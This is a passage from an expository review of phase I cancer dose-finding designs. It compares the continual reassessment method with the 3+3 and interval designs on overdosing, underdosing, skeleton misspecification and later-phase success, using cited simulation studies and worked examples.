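| Skeleton | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| True DLT rate | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The main version of the CRM starts at dose 4, where the skeleton matches the target of 0.25, but the first patient's true chance of a DLT at that dose is 50 percent.

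We can work out the next steps from the exponential prior and the power formula. If the first patient has a DLT, the average of θ falls from 1 to 0.42. The estimated rate at dose 2 becomes 0.28, and the second patient correctly receives that dose. But if the second patient has no DLT, the estimate for dose 3 falls to 0.32. This is closer to the target than the new estimate of 0.16 for dose 2, so the third patient receives too high a dose.

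If the first patient has no DLT, which is as likely as having one, the average θ rises to 1.42. The model then recommends dose 7, but the dose can rise only one level at a time, so the second patient receives dose 5, where the true DLT rate is 0.55. The third patient receives dose 3 if the second has a DLT and dose 6 if not. Both doses are above the MTD, so in half of all trials the first three patients are all treated above it.

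The median number of DLTs per trial was six under the CRM and three under the 3+3. Trial size explains part of this gap, since the CRM trials had 20 patients and the 3+3 trials a median of 12. As a proportion of patients, the figures are closer, at 30 percent under the CRM and 25 percent under the 3+3.

But even if all 20 CRM patients had received the MTD, they would have had only 4.4 DLTs on average. The CRM treated 36 percent of them at the MTD, which accounts for about 1.6 DLTs. If the average total was close to the median of six, and most of the overdosed patients received dose 3 or 4, the CRM treated roughly 8 to 11 of the 20 patients above the MTD. The 3+3 rule would treat about four patients above it. This difference favours the 3+3 and is much larger than on any of the three curves in the previous comparison.

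Two other versions of the CRM started lower, at dose 1, but both still had a median of six DLTs. Treating patients in groups of three reduced the median only to five, in trials of 18 patients. The skeleton has the right shape, but the model can learn that the drug is this toxic only from patients who have DLTs.

The CRM caused this extra toxicity but chose the correct dose only seven percentage points more often than the 3+3 did. The longer trials under the precision-based stopping rule were more accurate but had a median of 11 DLTs.

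Scenario 8 has a milder version of the same fault. The MTD is dose 4, but the skeleton led the CRM to start at dose 6, where the true DLT rate is 0.36. The CRM had a median of six DLTs in 20 patients, while the 3+3 had a median of three in 18. The CRM with groups of three also had a median of three DLTs, which suggests that a cautious start can be enough when the skeleton is less badly wrong.

### The risk of a badly overdosing trial

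Averages can hide an occasional trial that overdoses many people. An ethics committee approves one trial at a time, so it needs to know how likely such a trial is. *Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel Phase I trial designs* (Zhou, Yuan and Nie, 2018) therefore reviews the CRM and newer designs for reliability as well as accuracy and safety.

For the 3+3, we can calculate exactly how many patients to expect above the MTD. On the invented five-dose ladder, where doses 4 and 5 are above the MTD, an escalation-only trial overdoses 2.9 patients on average, but the number varies widely from trial to trial.

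| Patients treated above the MTD | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of 3+3 trials | 47.1 | 18.6 | 25.5 | 7.1 | 1.7 |

The trials that treat nobody above the MTD all stop at dose 3 or below, so they recommend either too low a dose or none. About 9 percent of trials treat nine or more people above the MTD.

The rule also limits the total number of DLTs. With no more than six patients at any dose, an escalation-only trial can have at most one DLT at each dose it passes and four at the dose where it stops. With seven doses, the maximum is ten DLTs, and reaching it is extremely unlikely.

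The CRM has no such limit on the number of patients at one dose. If early patients happen to tolerate a toxic dose well, investigators may keep using it until enough DLTs occur to change the estimate. In scenario 7, the average share of patients treated at the MTD was 36 percent under the CRM and 35 percent under the 3+3. But that share varied more between trials under the CRM, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, compared with 15 under the 3+3.

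Oron and Hoff (2018) studied this variation in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* by simulating CRM trials with 32 patients in groups of two. By the eighth group, about half of the trials had already given the same dose five times in a row. These trials were no more likely to have settled on the true MTD than trials that settled later. When Oron and Hoff kept the same 32 simulated patients and changed only the order in which they joined, the number treated at the MTD still varied almost as much.

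They also counted trials with many DLTs, using 2,000 randomly generated curves for each of two ladders, a target of 30 percent and 25 patients per trial. They compared the CRM with an up-and-down rule, which raises the dose after two patients in a row have no DLT and lowers it after every DLT. They didn't include the 3+3 in this comparison.

| Design | Seven doses: trials with 10 or more DLTs | Four doses: trials with 11 or more DLTs |
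|---|---|---|
| CRM | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Up-and-down rule | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Interval design (cumulative cohort) | 10.3% | 7.0% |

(The counts leave out the first patient. The interval design compares the observed DLT rate at the current dose with a range around the target.)

About one CRM trial in 20 therefore had an unusually high number of DLTs. If all 24 counted patients had received a target dose with a true DLT rate of 30 percent, 15 percent of trials would have had 10 or more DLTs and 7 percent would have had 11 or more. The CRM had fewer such trials than a design that always gave the target dose, because it lowers the dose when DLTs accumulate. This is reassuring about total harm, but we can't infer from it how often the CRM treats most of its patients above the MTD.

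Oron and Hoff also describe a real trial, published in 2004 by investigators at MD Anderson, that shows how badly the CRM can go wrong without restrictions. The trial had six dose levels, a target DLT rate of 30 percent and planned groups of six. The first group received level 3, and nobody had a DLT. The investigators then jumped to level 6, where three of four patients had DLTs. They moved down to level 4, where five of six did, and then back to level 3, where three of six did.

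In all, 11 of the 22 patients had DLTs. The investigators recommended level 3, where the combined DLT rate was three in 12. When Oron and Hoff repeated the calculation, the model favoured level 2, which no patient had received. Limiting escalation to one level at a time would have sent the second group to level 4 instead of level 6, but level 4 also proved far too toxic.

Another trial had 15 dose levels and a skeleton that put the MTD at level 10. After 16 patients at the first four levels had no DLTs, the investigators agreed to skip to level 7. The next two patients both had DLTs, but the model's recommended dose was now level 9. The investigators paused the trial, switched to a two-parameter model and a rule that penalised toxicity more heavily, and treated the remaining patients at level 6, where two of nine had DLTs. A simulated trial would have treated the next patients at level 9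 unless its design forbade raising the dose after a DLT.

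## How many patients are treated below the maximum tolerated dose, and what a low recommendation costs later

*Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* makes its claim about low doses as well as high ones. Whether the claim holds for low doses depends mostly on how many patients investigators treat at each step of the escalation, and much less on the model. With three patients per step, a CRM trial treats about as many people below the MTD as a 3+3 trial does, or more. With one patient per step, it can treat far fewer.

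### Shares and counts below the MTD

The 3+3 treated about half of its patients below the MTD on all three curves that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated. In a review they cite of 41 completed 3+3 trials, the share was about 45 percent. The CRM treated a slightly smaller share of its patients below the MTD on two of the curves, but a larger number on all three.

| Curve | Share below the MTD, 3+3 | Share below the MTD, CRM | Patients below the MTD, 3+3 | Patients below the MTD, CRM |
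|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 50% | 44% | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Middle | 49% | 43% | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| Flat | 50% | 50% | 6.8 | 10.4 |

(The 3+3 figures are for the version without de-escalation, and its patient counts are exact calculations. The CRM counts are the average share times the maximum trial size.)

On these curves, the 3+3 treats close to the minimum possible number of patients at low doses. The MTD is dose 3, so investigators who start at dose 1, treat three patients at a time and never skip a dose must treat six patients before they reach it. On average, the 3+3 treats less than one additional patient below the MTD. A large share of its patients are underdosed because the trial must treat those six first and treats few patients once it reaches the MTD.

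The CRM trials were larger, so to compare the designs fairly we enlarge the 3+3 trials as in the previous section, by adding patients at the recommended dose. The average numbers of patients are then as follows.

| Curve | Design | Below the MTD | At the MTD | Above the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | Enlarged 3+3 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| | CRM | 9.2 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Middle | Enlarged 3+3 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
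| | CRM | 10.4 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Flat | Enlarged 3+3 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| | CRM | 10.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Even when the trials are the same size, the CRM treats slightly more patients below the MTD than the 3+3 does. Its advantage on these curves is that it treats fewer patients above the MTD and a few more at the MTD. That gives patients a reason to prefer the CRM if they are worried about side effects, but not if they are worried about receiving too little of the drug.

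Two other designs in the study treated a smaller share of patients below the MTD. Simple accelerated titration, which starts with one patient per dose, treated 30 to 32 percent below it, or only two or three people per trial. Escalation with overdose control treated 40 percent below it on the steep curve and about 23 percent on the other two. The tradeoff for both designs is the heavier overdosing described in the previous section.

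### A lower starting dose

In most first trials in people, the MTD is more than two steps above the starting dose. When Ananthakrishnan and colleagues added lower doses to the steep curve, each half the next one up, accuracy barely changed, but the share of underdosed patients rose sharply.

| Starting dose, as a share of the MTD | Share below the MTD, 3+3 | Share below the MTD, CRM | Patients below the MTD, 3+3 | Patients below the MTD, CRM |
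|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 44% | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 15% | 60% | 51% | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| 7% | 66% | 56% | 12.5 | 15.2 |
| 4% | 71% | 61% | 15.5 | 18.3 |

The CRM's advantage in the share of patients treated below the MTD grows from six percentage points to ten, but the difference in the number of patients stays the same. Each added level means about three more patients treated below the MTD in both designs, and the CRM trial always treats about three more such patients than the 3+3 trial. The model can't shorten escalation if investigators have to treat a group of three at every level along the way.

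The measure also doesn't show how weak some of these doses are, because it counts a patient who receives 60 percent of the MTD the same as one who receives 4 percent. In a trial with the lowest starting dose, about nine people receive 15 percent of the MTD or less, whichever design the investigators use. Accelerated titration would give such doses to about three people, and it treated only about five patients below the MTD.

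### One patient at a time, or three

Iasonos and colleagues compared versions of the CRM that raise the dose at different speeds, and reported the share of patients treated at the MTD. The table includes their restricted CRM, which starts at the lowest dose and treats patients one at a time.

| Scenario | True MTD | 3+3 | CRM in groups of three | Restricted CRM | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dose 5 of 5 | 18% | 20% | 44% | 44% |
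| 2 | Dose 5 of 5 | 16% | 23% | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | Dose 5 of 5 | 13% | 21% | 46% | 54% |
| 4 | Dose 8 of 8 | 11% | 13% | 39% | 46% |
| 5 | Dose 8 of 8 | 7% | 13% | 33% | 33% |
| 6 | Dose 7 of 8 | 10% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 7 | Dose 2 of 8 | 35% | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| 8 | Dose 4 of 8 | 22% | 22% | 31% | 31% |

The 3+3 treated 7 to 35 percent of patients at the MTD, and the main version of the CRM treated 18 to 55 percent. The main version's average lead over the eight scenarios was 23 percentage points. The CRM in groups of three led the 3+3 by an average of only 3 points, although it chose the right dose as often as the main version.

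Scenario 1 gives the cleanest comparison, because its skeleton makes even the main version of the CRM start at dose 1. Investigators who treat one patient at a time can reach dose 5 after four patients, which leaves 16 of the 20 for the top dose. With groups of three, they need 12 patients to reach it. The grouped trials could end once six patients had received the estimated MTD, so a trial that escalated without delay would treat 6 of 18 patients, or 33 percent, at the top dose. With eight doses, it would treat 6 of 27, or 22 percent. DLTs at lower doses delay many trials, so the averages are lower.

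The grouped version keeps its accuracy because the model pools results across doses, so the patients who received low doses still help identify the right one. In the scenarios where the MTD was the highest of eight doses, the grouped trials also had a median of 27 patients rather than 20.

In scenarios 1 to 5 the MTD is the top dose, so every patient treated at another dose was underdosed. Multiplying the shares by the trial sizes gives roughly 15 or 16 underdosed patients per 3+3 trial with five doses, compared with 9 to 11 under the main version of the CRM. With eight doses, the numbers are about 24 or 25 and 11 to 13. Here the CRM does greatly reduce underdosing. The CRM in groups of three loses most of that reduction, with about 14 underdosed patients per trial with five doses and 23 or 24 with eight.

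A higher starting dose explains only a little of the saving. In scenario 4, the main version started at dose 4 and treated 46 percent of patients at the MTD, compared with 39 percent for the restricted version, which started at dose 1. Investigators can therefore start cautiously and treat only modestly fewer patients at the MTD, provided that they don't also require three patients per level.

The saving disappears in scenario 7, where the MTD is only the second dose. The shares also vary widely between trials. In scenario 2, the CRM's average of 55 percent has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so some trials treat very few people at the right dose.

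Treating patients one at a time lengthens the trial and means that investigators raise the dose on the evidence of one person. Iasonos and colleagues favoured their compromise, with one result outstanding, because it saves time without committing three patients to each low dose.

### What a weak recommendation costs in later trials

A phase I trial treats perhaps 20 people, but the dose it recommends may later be given to hundreds. Conaway and Petroni (2019), in *The Impact of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Drug Development Process*, tried to measure the effect of that recommendation on later trials. They simulated a drug's development from phase I through two phase III trials, the large randomised comparisons with standard treatment that usually decide whether a drug is approved. They modelled the drug on pembrolizumab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours.

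Choosing the CRM over the 3+3 raised the chance that both phase III trials succeeded by 7.7 percentage points with 24 patients in phase I, and by 12.2 points with 36. Among 100 drugs like this one, about 8 to 12 more would succeed from changing only the design of the first and smallest trial. Some of the larger gain with 36 patients presumably reflects trial size, because a 3+3 trial can't use the extra planned patients.

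A simple calculation shows why the phase I dose can matter so much. Suppose that each phase III trial has a 90 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the drug works as well as planned. If a weaker dose delivers only a fraction b of the planned benefit, the chance of success in one trial is:

chance of success = Φ(3.24 × b − 1.96)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and 3.24 is the value that gives 90 percent when b is 1. If the two trials are independent, squaring the result gives the chance that both succeed.

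| Share of the planned benefit | One trial succeeds | Both trials succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 81% |
| 75% | 68% | 46% |
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 25% | 13% | 2% |

A dose with half the benefit still helps patients, but the drug would probably fail. The investigators would likely conclude that the drug doesn't work, when the dose was too low.

These chances can be combined with how often each design named too low a dose, the right dose and too high a dose on the middle curve (32, 49 and 19 percent of trials for the 3+3, and 18, 74 and 8 percent for the CRM). If every dose below the MTD gives half the benefit, and the MTD and all higher doses give the full benefit, the chance that both phase III trials succeed after a 3+3 trial is:

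0.32 × 0.13 + 0.49 × 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.59

After a CRM trial it is 0.69. The next table repeats the calculation for two other assumptions about the drug.

| Benefit below, at and above the MTD | Both trials succeed, 3+3 | Both trials succeed, CRM |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 100%, 150% | 63% | 70% |
| 50%, 100%, 100% | 59% | 69% |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 81% | 81% |

(The calculation leaves out phase II and ignores patients who stop treatment because of side effects.)

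The gains in the first two rows are similar in size to the one Conaway and Petroni found. In the last row there is no gain, because a recommendation below the MTD loses nothing. The value of finding the MTD more often therefore depends on how the drug's benefit changes with dose, which neither design measures.

Conaway and Petroni assumed that their example drug worked best at its highest dose. Under that assumption, every trial that stops too early gives up some benefit, and stopping too early is the 3+3's most common mistake. The assumption therefore favours whichever design escalates further. They also put 20,000 hypothetical drugs through the same process. Using many drugs guards against choosing a single example that suits one design, but the average result still depends on how many of the drugs work better at each higher dose.

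### When more drug does no more good

Pembrolizumab itself doesn't seem to behave like the drug in the simulation. *KEYNOTE-010*, a randomised trial in lung cancer, compared 2 mg and 10 mg per kilogram of body weight with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. *Is more better?* (Brock, Homer and colleagues, 2021) describes survival and tumour response at the two doses as very similar. An earlier trial with 495 patients also found comparable efficacy across this range, according to *Immune checkpoint-targeted antibodies*.

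The survival estimates are compatible with a modest advantage at the higher dose. *Development of PD-1 and PD-L1 inhibitors as a form of cancer immunotherapy* gives the risk of death relative to docetaxel as 0.71 at 2 mg/kg (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.88) and 0.61 at 10 mg/kg (0.49 to 0.75), but the intervals overlap heavily. Severe side effects from treatment were about equally common, at 13 percent on the lower dose and 16 percent on the higher.

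A biological explanation for such a flat response is that pembrolizumab blocks a receptor on immune cells, and low doses already block nearly all the receptors it can reach. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Dosing* reports this saturation, which leaves little for a higher dose to add. In *Evaluation of dosing strategy for pembrolizumab for oncology indications*, Freshwater, Kondic and colleagues (2017) looked for a fixed dose that would keep patients within the range of near-maximal efficacy. Most of them worked for Merck, which makes the drug. The approved dose became 200 mg every three weeks, or about 2.7 mg/kg for a 75 kg person. A simulation that took 10 mg/kg as the MTD would count everyone on the approved dose as underdosed.

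*Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* describes a 3+3 trial of nivolumab, a similar antibody, that tested 1, 3 and 10 mg/kg without reaching an MTD. After seeing early signs that the drug was working, the investigators added groups at 0.1 and 0.3 mg/kg to look for the lowest dose that worked, which counting DLTs can't identify.

Brock and colleagues tested the assumption more broadly. They collected results from 115 papers on dose-finding trials published between 2008 and 2014, most of which had used model-based designs. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which could rise, fall or level off with the dose, to each of 155 sets of DLT results and 93 sets of tumour responses. The DLT rate usually rose with the dose, but the response rate mostly did not, even for chemotherapy.

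That finding is weaker than it may look. Some of the datasets had fewer than ten patients, so they could easily miss a real difference in response. Brock and colleagues answer that the same trials were large enough to show the rise in toxicity, but they concede that this rise may be exaggerated, because investigators keep raising the dose until toxicity appears. The papers also rarely reported survival by dose, so the analysis would have missed a benefit that appeared only in survival. They also cite another analysis in which response rates rose modestly as doses approached the one recommended for phase II.

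One study, *Clinical benefit in Phase-I trials of novel molecularly targeted agents*, compared survival among three groups of phase I patients, divided by the share of the eventual MTD they had received. Median survival was 30, 48 and 41 weeks, from the lowest share to the highest. These differences could easily be due to chance, and only five patients in the whole study had a partial response. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to their doses. The results don't support the idea that patients need the full MTD, but they can't rule out harm at the lowest doses, where survival was shortest.

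The older assumption holds up better for chemotherapy, which works better near the MTD according to *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*. *How to calculate the dose of chemotherapy* reports that, for most cancers, raising the dose above the standard one adds toxicity without benefit, while deliberately reducing it substantially weakens the effect. These findings come from studies of established treatments, which are probably a better guide than tumour responses in small phase I trials. A phase I trial of such a drug that stops a level or two early can therefore recommend a dose that is substantially less effective.

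When a drug's benefit levels off below the MTD, finding the MTD accurately can harm patients. Suppose that dose 2 on the invented five-dose ladder, with a DLT rate of 0.10, already gives the full benefit, while dose 3 is still the MTD, with a rate of 0.25. A design that always found the MTD would recommend dose 3. Among 300 patients in a later trial, dose 3 would cause about 45 more people to have a DLT than dose 2 would, with no gain in efficacy. The escalation-only 3+3 would recommend dose 2 in 35 percent of trials.

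This hardly supports the 3+3, because the design arrives at dose 2 by accident. It recommends dose 1, which might be too weak, in 9 percent of trials, and dose 3 or higher in 53 percent. Investigators have to measure the benefit to find where it levels off. Brock and colleagues recommend designs that choose doses by efficacy and toxicity together, and many now exist. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* counted 491 new or extended methods, of which 199 use both outcomes to recommend a dose. Such trials need more patients than a traditional phase I trial, and they work only if doctors can see a response about as quickly as a side effect. Even then, tumour shrinkage may not reliably predict whether patients live longer.

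## When the advantage of the continual reassessment method shrinks or disappears

The CRM outperformed the 3+3 in all 15 scenarios of the three main studies, but other simulations have found a much smaller advantage, and sometimes none. Some of these results come from a poor skeleton. Others come from comparing the CRM with rules that are almost as simple as the 3+3 but have a target DLT rate or treat more patients.

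### Three doses and an uncertain skeleton

Hinsley asked whether the CRM still helps when a trial has only three doses. Trials under either design could treat up to 18 patients, the most a 3+3 trial with three doses can need. Hinsley ran 10,000 simulated trials under six scenarios, and tried the CRM with three priors (sets of guessed DLT rates) and groups of two or three patients.

| Design | Patients per group | Average PCS | Range across scenarios |
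|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 3 | 45.7 | 29.8 to 63.2 |
| CRM, prior 1 | 3 | 49.3 | 28.3 to 92.2 |
| CRM, prior 1 | 2 | 39.1 | 11.9 to 84.2 |
| CRM, prior 2 | 3 | 36.1 | 9.7 to 81.2 |
| CRM, prior 2 | 2 | 38.7 | 10.1 to 83.8 |
| CRM, prior 3 | 3 | 45.8 | 19.9 to 56.0 |
| CRM, prior 3 | 2 | 41.2 | 20.9 to 62.9 |

Of the six versions of the CRM, only one clearly beat the 3+3, by about 4 points. One matched it, and the other four were 4 to 10 points worse.

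The CRM picked the right dose in anywhere from 10 to 92 percent of trials, and this range is more worrying than the averages. Even random choice among three doses would succeed a third of the time, well above the CRM's worst result. Hinsley attributes such results to the prior, saying the CRM can perform poorly when it is far from the true rates. Investigators can't know beforehand whether their prior is close, and James and colleagues note that there is little guidance on how to choose one.

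Having only three doses also helps the 3+3, because there are fewer places where a trial can stop too early. But the CRM still led by 9 to 28 points in the kidney disease scenarios, which had only four doses, so Hinsley's result is probably due more to the priors than to the number of doses. That result comes from a conference abstract that lists neither the priors nor the true rates, so readers can't judge how unrealistic the priors were in the cases where the CRM did worse.

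Hinsley concludes only that, when the DLT rates are hard to guess, a three-dose trial gains nothing from the CRM unless it treats more patients. Iasonos and colleagues likewise found that, with a limited number of doses, the CRM and the 3+3 design needed similar total sample sizes and reached the MTD about as quickly.

### A skeleton with the wrong shape

The scenarios of Iasonos and colleagues didn't test skeletons with the wrong shape, which no value of θ can correct. A related conference poster, *Is the Continual Reassessment Method Superior to the Standard 3+3*, suggests why. Iasonos, Riedel and Spriggs assumed that the true dose-toxicity curve followed the hyperbolic tangent, the function that O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher had built into the original CRM, so the simulated drug had the same kind of curve as the model.

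Oron and Hoff tried several other kinds of curves. They simulated trials with six doses, a target of 30 percent and 32 patients treated in pairs, and made each dose the MTD in one scenario. They compared the CRM with the interval design described earlier and with an up-and-down rule, which raises the dose if neither patient in a pair has a DLT and lowers it otherwise. The table gives the PCS.

| True MTD | CRM, 16 patients | CRM, 32 patients | Interval design, 32 patients | Up-and-down, 32 patients |
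|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 1 | 50 | 62 | 64 | 61 |
| Dose 2 | 37 | 47 | 53 | 51 |
| Dose 3 | 58 | 68 | 67 | 63 |
| Dose 4 | 47 | 59 | 46 | 48 |
| Dose 5 | 39 | 47 | 43 | 45 |
| Dose 6 | 26 | 29 | 49 | 55 |

When dose 6 was the MTD, doubling the number of patients raised the CRM's accuracy by only three points, and both simpler designs did far better. The power formula shows how this can happen. In the skeleton, the DLT rates at doses 5 and 6 were 0.60 and 0.78. Suppose the true rates are 0.20 and 0.30. A θ of 3.15 turns 0.60 into 0.20, but it turns 0.78 into 0.46. After treating many patients at dose 5, the investigators would correctly estimate its rate at 20 percent, but they would estimate the rate at dose 6 at 46 percent and stay at dose 5. Treating more patients at dose 5 would make them more confident in the wrong MTD.

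A different prior can help the CRM find some doses, but mostly by making it worse at finding others. When Oron and Hoff kept the skeleton but used a prior that favoured the higher doses, the CRM found dose 6 in 41 percent of trials. With a prior that favoured the lower doses, it found dose 6 in 7 percent of trials and dose 3 in 73 percent, the latter more often than any design in the table.

Most skeletons probably have the wrong shape. According to Oron and Hoff, earlier work with randomly generated curves found that most of them fail the conditions under which the CRM is sure to reach the MTD in a very large trial, and that most also fail the corresponding conditions for the interval design. Averaged over the six scenarios in the table, the three designs were almost equal, at 52 percent for the CRM and 54 percent for each of the others.

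### A low MTD, and two doses that are nearly the same

The CRM's lead was also small in two of the scenarios that Iasonos and colleagues simulated. In scenario 7, where the MTD was the second of eight doses, the CRM found it in 48 percent of trials and the 3+3 in 41 percent.

A low MTD suits the 3+3 because the trial has fewer doses to pass before reaching it. In scenario 7, where the MTD was dose 2, the chance of passing doses 1 and 2 and then stopping at dose 3 was 0.906 × 0.665 × 0.674, or 41 percent. In scenario 5, where the trial had to pass seven doses, the 3+3 was right in 23 percent of trials. Still, the CRM led by 28 points in the kidney scenario where the MTD was also dose 2. The difference is that the skeleton in scenario 7 put the DLT rate at the MTD at 0.05, when the true rate was 0.22. The same error led the CRM to overdose many patients in that scenario.

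In scenario 6, the CRM led by only a single point, mainly because of how the measure defined a correct choice. Doses 7 and 8 had true rates of 0.24 and 0.28 against a target of 0.25, but only dose 7 counted as correct. The difference between the two rates is too small to matter to a doctor, and by the reasoning used earlier for the flat curve, investigators would need about 1,800 patients at dose 7 to detect it reliably.

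The 3+3 selected one of these two doses in about 37 percent of trials. Iasonos and colleagues don't report how often the CRM selected dose 8, so the CRM's real advantage in this scenario could be much larger than one percentage point.

PCS can fall even when a design's recommendations improve. Adding doses with true rates of 0.15 and 0.20 to the invented five-dose ladder cut the PCS of the escalation-only 3+3 from 37 to 21 percent. But the chance of recommending a dose with a true rate within five percentage points of the target rose from 37 to 41 percent, and the average distance between the target and the true rate at the recommended dose fell from 10.1 to 9.2 points.

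### Measures that count near misses

One remedy is to count a selected dose as correct if its true DLT rate is close enough to the target. Liu and colleagues allowed a margin of five percentage points either way when they compared seven designs. The success rate then depends on the margin. For a target of 0.30, their own design's success rate rose from 48 percent with no margin to 67 percent with a margin of six points. The margin also affects how that design chooses doses, but the share of patients with a DLT hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from the looser definition of success.

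A margin can also make a scenario meaningless. Liu and colleagues used one in which the six true toxicity rates ran from 0.25 to 0.35, so every dose counted as correct and a design could fail only by recommending no dose.

The accuracy index described earlier weights each error by its distance from the target, so it needs no cut-off. It works best for comparing designs within one scenario. Adding the two doses to the invented ladder lowers the index for the 3+3 from 0.37 to 0.32, even though the design's average error shrinks, because picking a dose at random would also do better on the new ladder.

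The index treats a dose whose toxicity is 10 points above the target as no worse than one 10 points below it. Many doctors would disagree, and they can give errors on the high side more weight. The CRM chose too high a dose more often than the 3+3 in two of the kidney scenarios. For the 3+3 to score better in those scenarios, each point above the target would have to count about seven times as much as each point below it where the MTD was dose 2, and about nine times as much where the MTD was dose 3.

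Those ratios are high enough that most teams would probably still prefer the CRM in these two scenarios. A team would learn more from a simulation if it stated its own ratio before seeing any results than if it compared PCS alone.

### More patients, a target, or the model

Unlike the 3+3, the CRM has a target toxicity rate and uses a curve to link the doses. It also often treats more patients. Counting rules with larger samples help separate the effects of these differences, because they add patients without adding a model.

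Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated three such rules. Under the 3+3+3, investigators who see two DLTs in six patients treat three more and move up if none of those has a DLT. Under the 4+4, they move up after no DLTs in four patients or at most two in eight. Under the 5+5, they move up after none in five or at most two in ten. The results below are for escalation only, and the chances of moving up and stopping are calculated exactly.

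| Design | Chance of moving past a dose with a rate of 0.20 | Chance of stopping at a dose with a rate of 0.34 | Average patients | PCS, steep curve | PCS, middle curve | PCS, flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 13 to 15 | 68 | 49 | 37 |
| 3+3+3 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 14 to 17 | 76 | 54 | 40 |
| 4+4 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 19 to 24 | 80 | 57 | 41 |
| 5+5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 23 to 27 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
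| mTPI | – | – | up to 21 or 24 | 76 | 63 | 45 |
| BOIN | – | – | up to 21 or 24 | 72 | 59 | 40 |
| CRM | – | – | up to 21 or 24 | 76 | 74 | 54 |

On the steep curve, the 3+3+3 was as accurate as the CRM with an average of only 14 patients, and the 4+4 was more accurate. Both rules move past the MTD more readily than the 3+3 does, and a trial must move past the MTD before it can name that dose. This does little harm on the steep curve, where the next dose causes DLTs in 71 percent of patients and almost any rule will stop. On the flat curve, more trials also continue past dose 4, so most of the benefit disappears. The 5+5 is better at stopping, but it treated more patients than the CRM and was still less accurate, by 9 percentage points on the flat curve and 16 on the middle one.

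The choice of target can matter as much as the number of patients. With a target of 0.10, the MTD on the flat curve is dose 2, and the 3+3 found it in 27 percent of trials. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also adapted the 5+5 to that target by lowering its limits on the number of DLTs, and this version found the MTD in about 43 percent. With a target of 0.33, the MTD is dose 4. Rules aimed at a rate of about 0.20 found it in 20 to 31 percent of trials, while two rules with larger groups, aimed at higher rates, found it in about 40 percent. Some of these gains come from the larger groups, but they show that investigators can aim a counting rule at a target by choosing the counts to fit it.

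Liu and colleagues built their i3+3 design around this idea. Investigators set a target and an interval around it. They raise the dose if the observed DLT rate at the current dose is below the interval and repeat the dose if the rate is inside it. If the rate is above the interval, they recalculate it with one fewer DLT. If the new rate is below the interval, they repeat the dose, because a single patient's result moved the rate from below the interval to above it. Otherwise, they lower the dose.

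In the earlier worked example, there were two DLTs in six patients at dose 3. With a target of 0.25 and an interval from 0.20 to 0.30, the observed rate of 0.33 is too high, but one fewer DLT would give 0.17, which is too low. From this, the investigators can work out by hand that the trial stays at dose 3, as it would under the CRM. A 3+3 trial would stop and return to dose 2.

Across 42 scenarios with up to 30 patients per trial, the i3+3 identified the MTD about as reliably as the CRM, and both did better than the 3+3. Liu and colleagues argue that a simple rule can perform as well as the CRM because safety rules leave few decisions to the model. Their version of the CRM could not skip doses, raise the dose straight after a group with too many DLTs, or return to a dose that looked clearly too toxic. They expect models to be more useful in harder problems, such as trials with many similar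 doses or late side effects.

The simulations by Liu and colleagues don't support describing the i3+3 as commonly inferior to designs that use a model. *Key Considerations for Drug Development Pipelines in Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Hinsley, 2026) describes rule-based designs that way and lists the i3+3 among them. The description is fair for the 3+3.

On the middle curve, mTPI achieved just over half of the CRM's lead over the 3+3, and BOIN achieved about two-fifths of it. Both designs have a target toxicity rate, but neither fits a curve linking the doses.

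Liu and colleagues, and separately Oron and Hoff, used a wider range of curves, and neither group found a consistent advantage for the CRM over simpler designs with a target. However, the CRM beat BOIN in all ten scenarios of the 2025 level-set study, by an average of seven points. Much of the CRM's lead over the 3+3 probably comes from having a target and continuing to treat patients near it. The model itself seems to add accuracy on some curves and reduce it on others.

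Trial size can't fully explain the CRM's advantage either. In Oron and Hoff's simulations, going from 16 to 32 patients raised each design's accuracy by about 10 points on average. But the CRM also clearly outperformed the 3+3 in several scenarios where its trials were no larger.

### Luck and early settling

The doses the CRM gives patients can vary widely from one trial to the next, which averages don't show. In Oron and Hoff's scenario where dose 3 was the MTD, the CRM gave that dose to an average of about 8.5 of 15 pairs of patients, but to two pairs or fewer in 14 percent of trials. In another scenario, where the starting dose was the MTD, one trial in five moved off that dose immediately and never returned to it.

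They found the same pattern on the randomly generated curves described earlier.

| Share of trials | CRM, seven doses | Up-and-down, seven doses | CRM, four doses | Up-and-down, four doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of patients received the MTD | 43% | 12% | 71% | 36% |
| Fewer patients received the MTD than if all doses were used equally | 29% | 14% | 18% | 4% |

The CRM is therefore much more likely than the up-and-down rule to produce a very good trial, but also more likely to produce a bad one. The up-and-down rule avoids both extremes because it keeps moving between neighbouring doses and rarely gives more than half of the patients the same dose.

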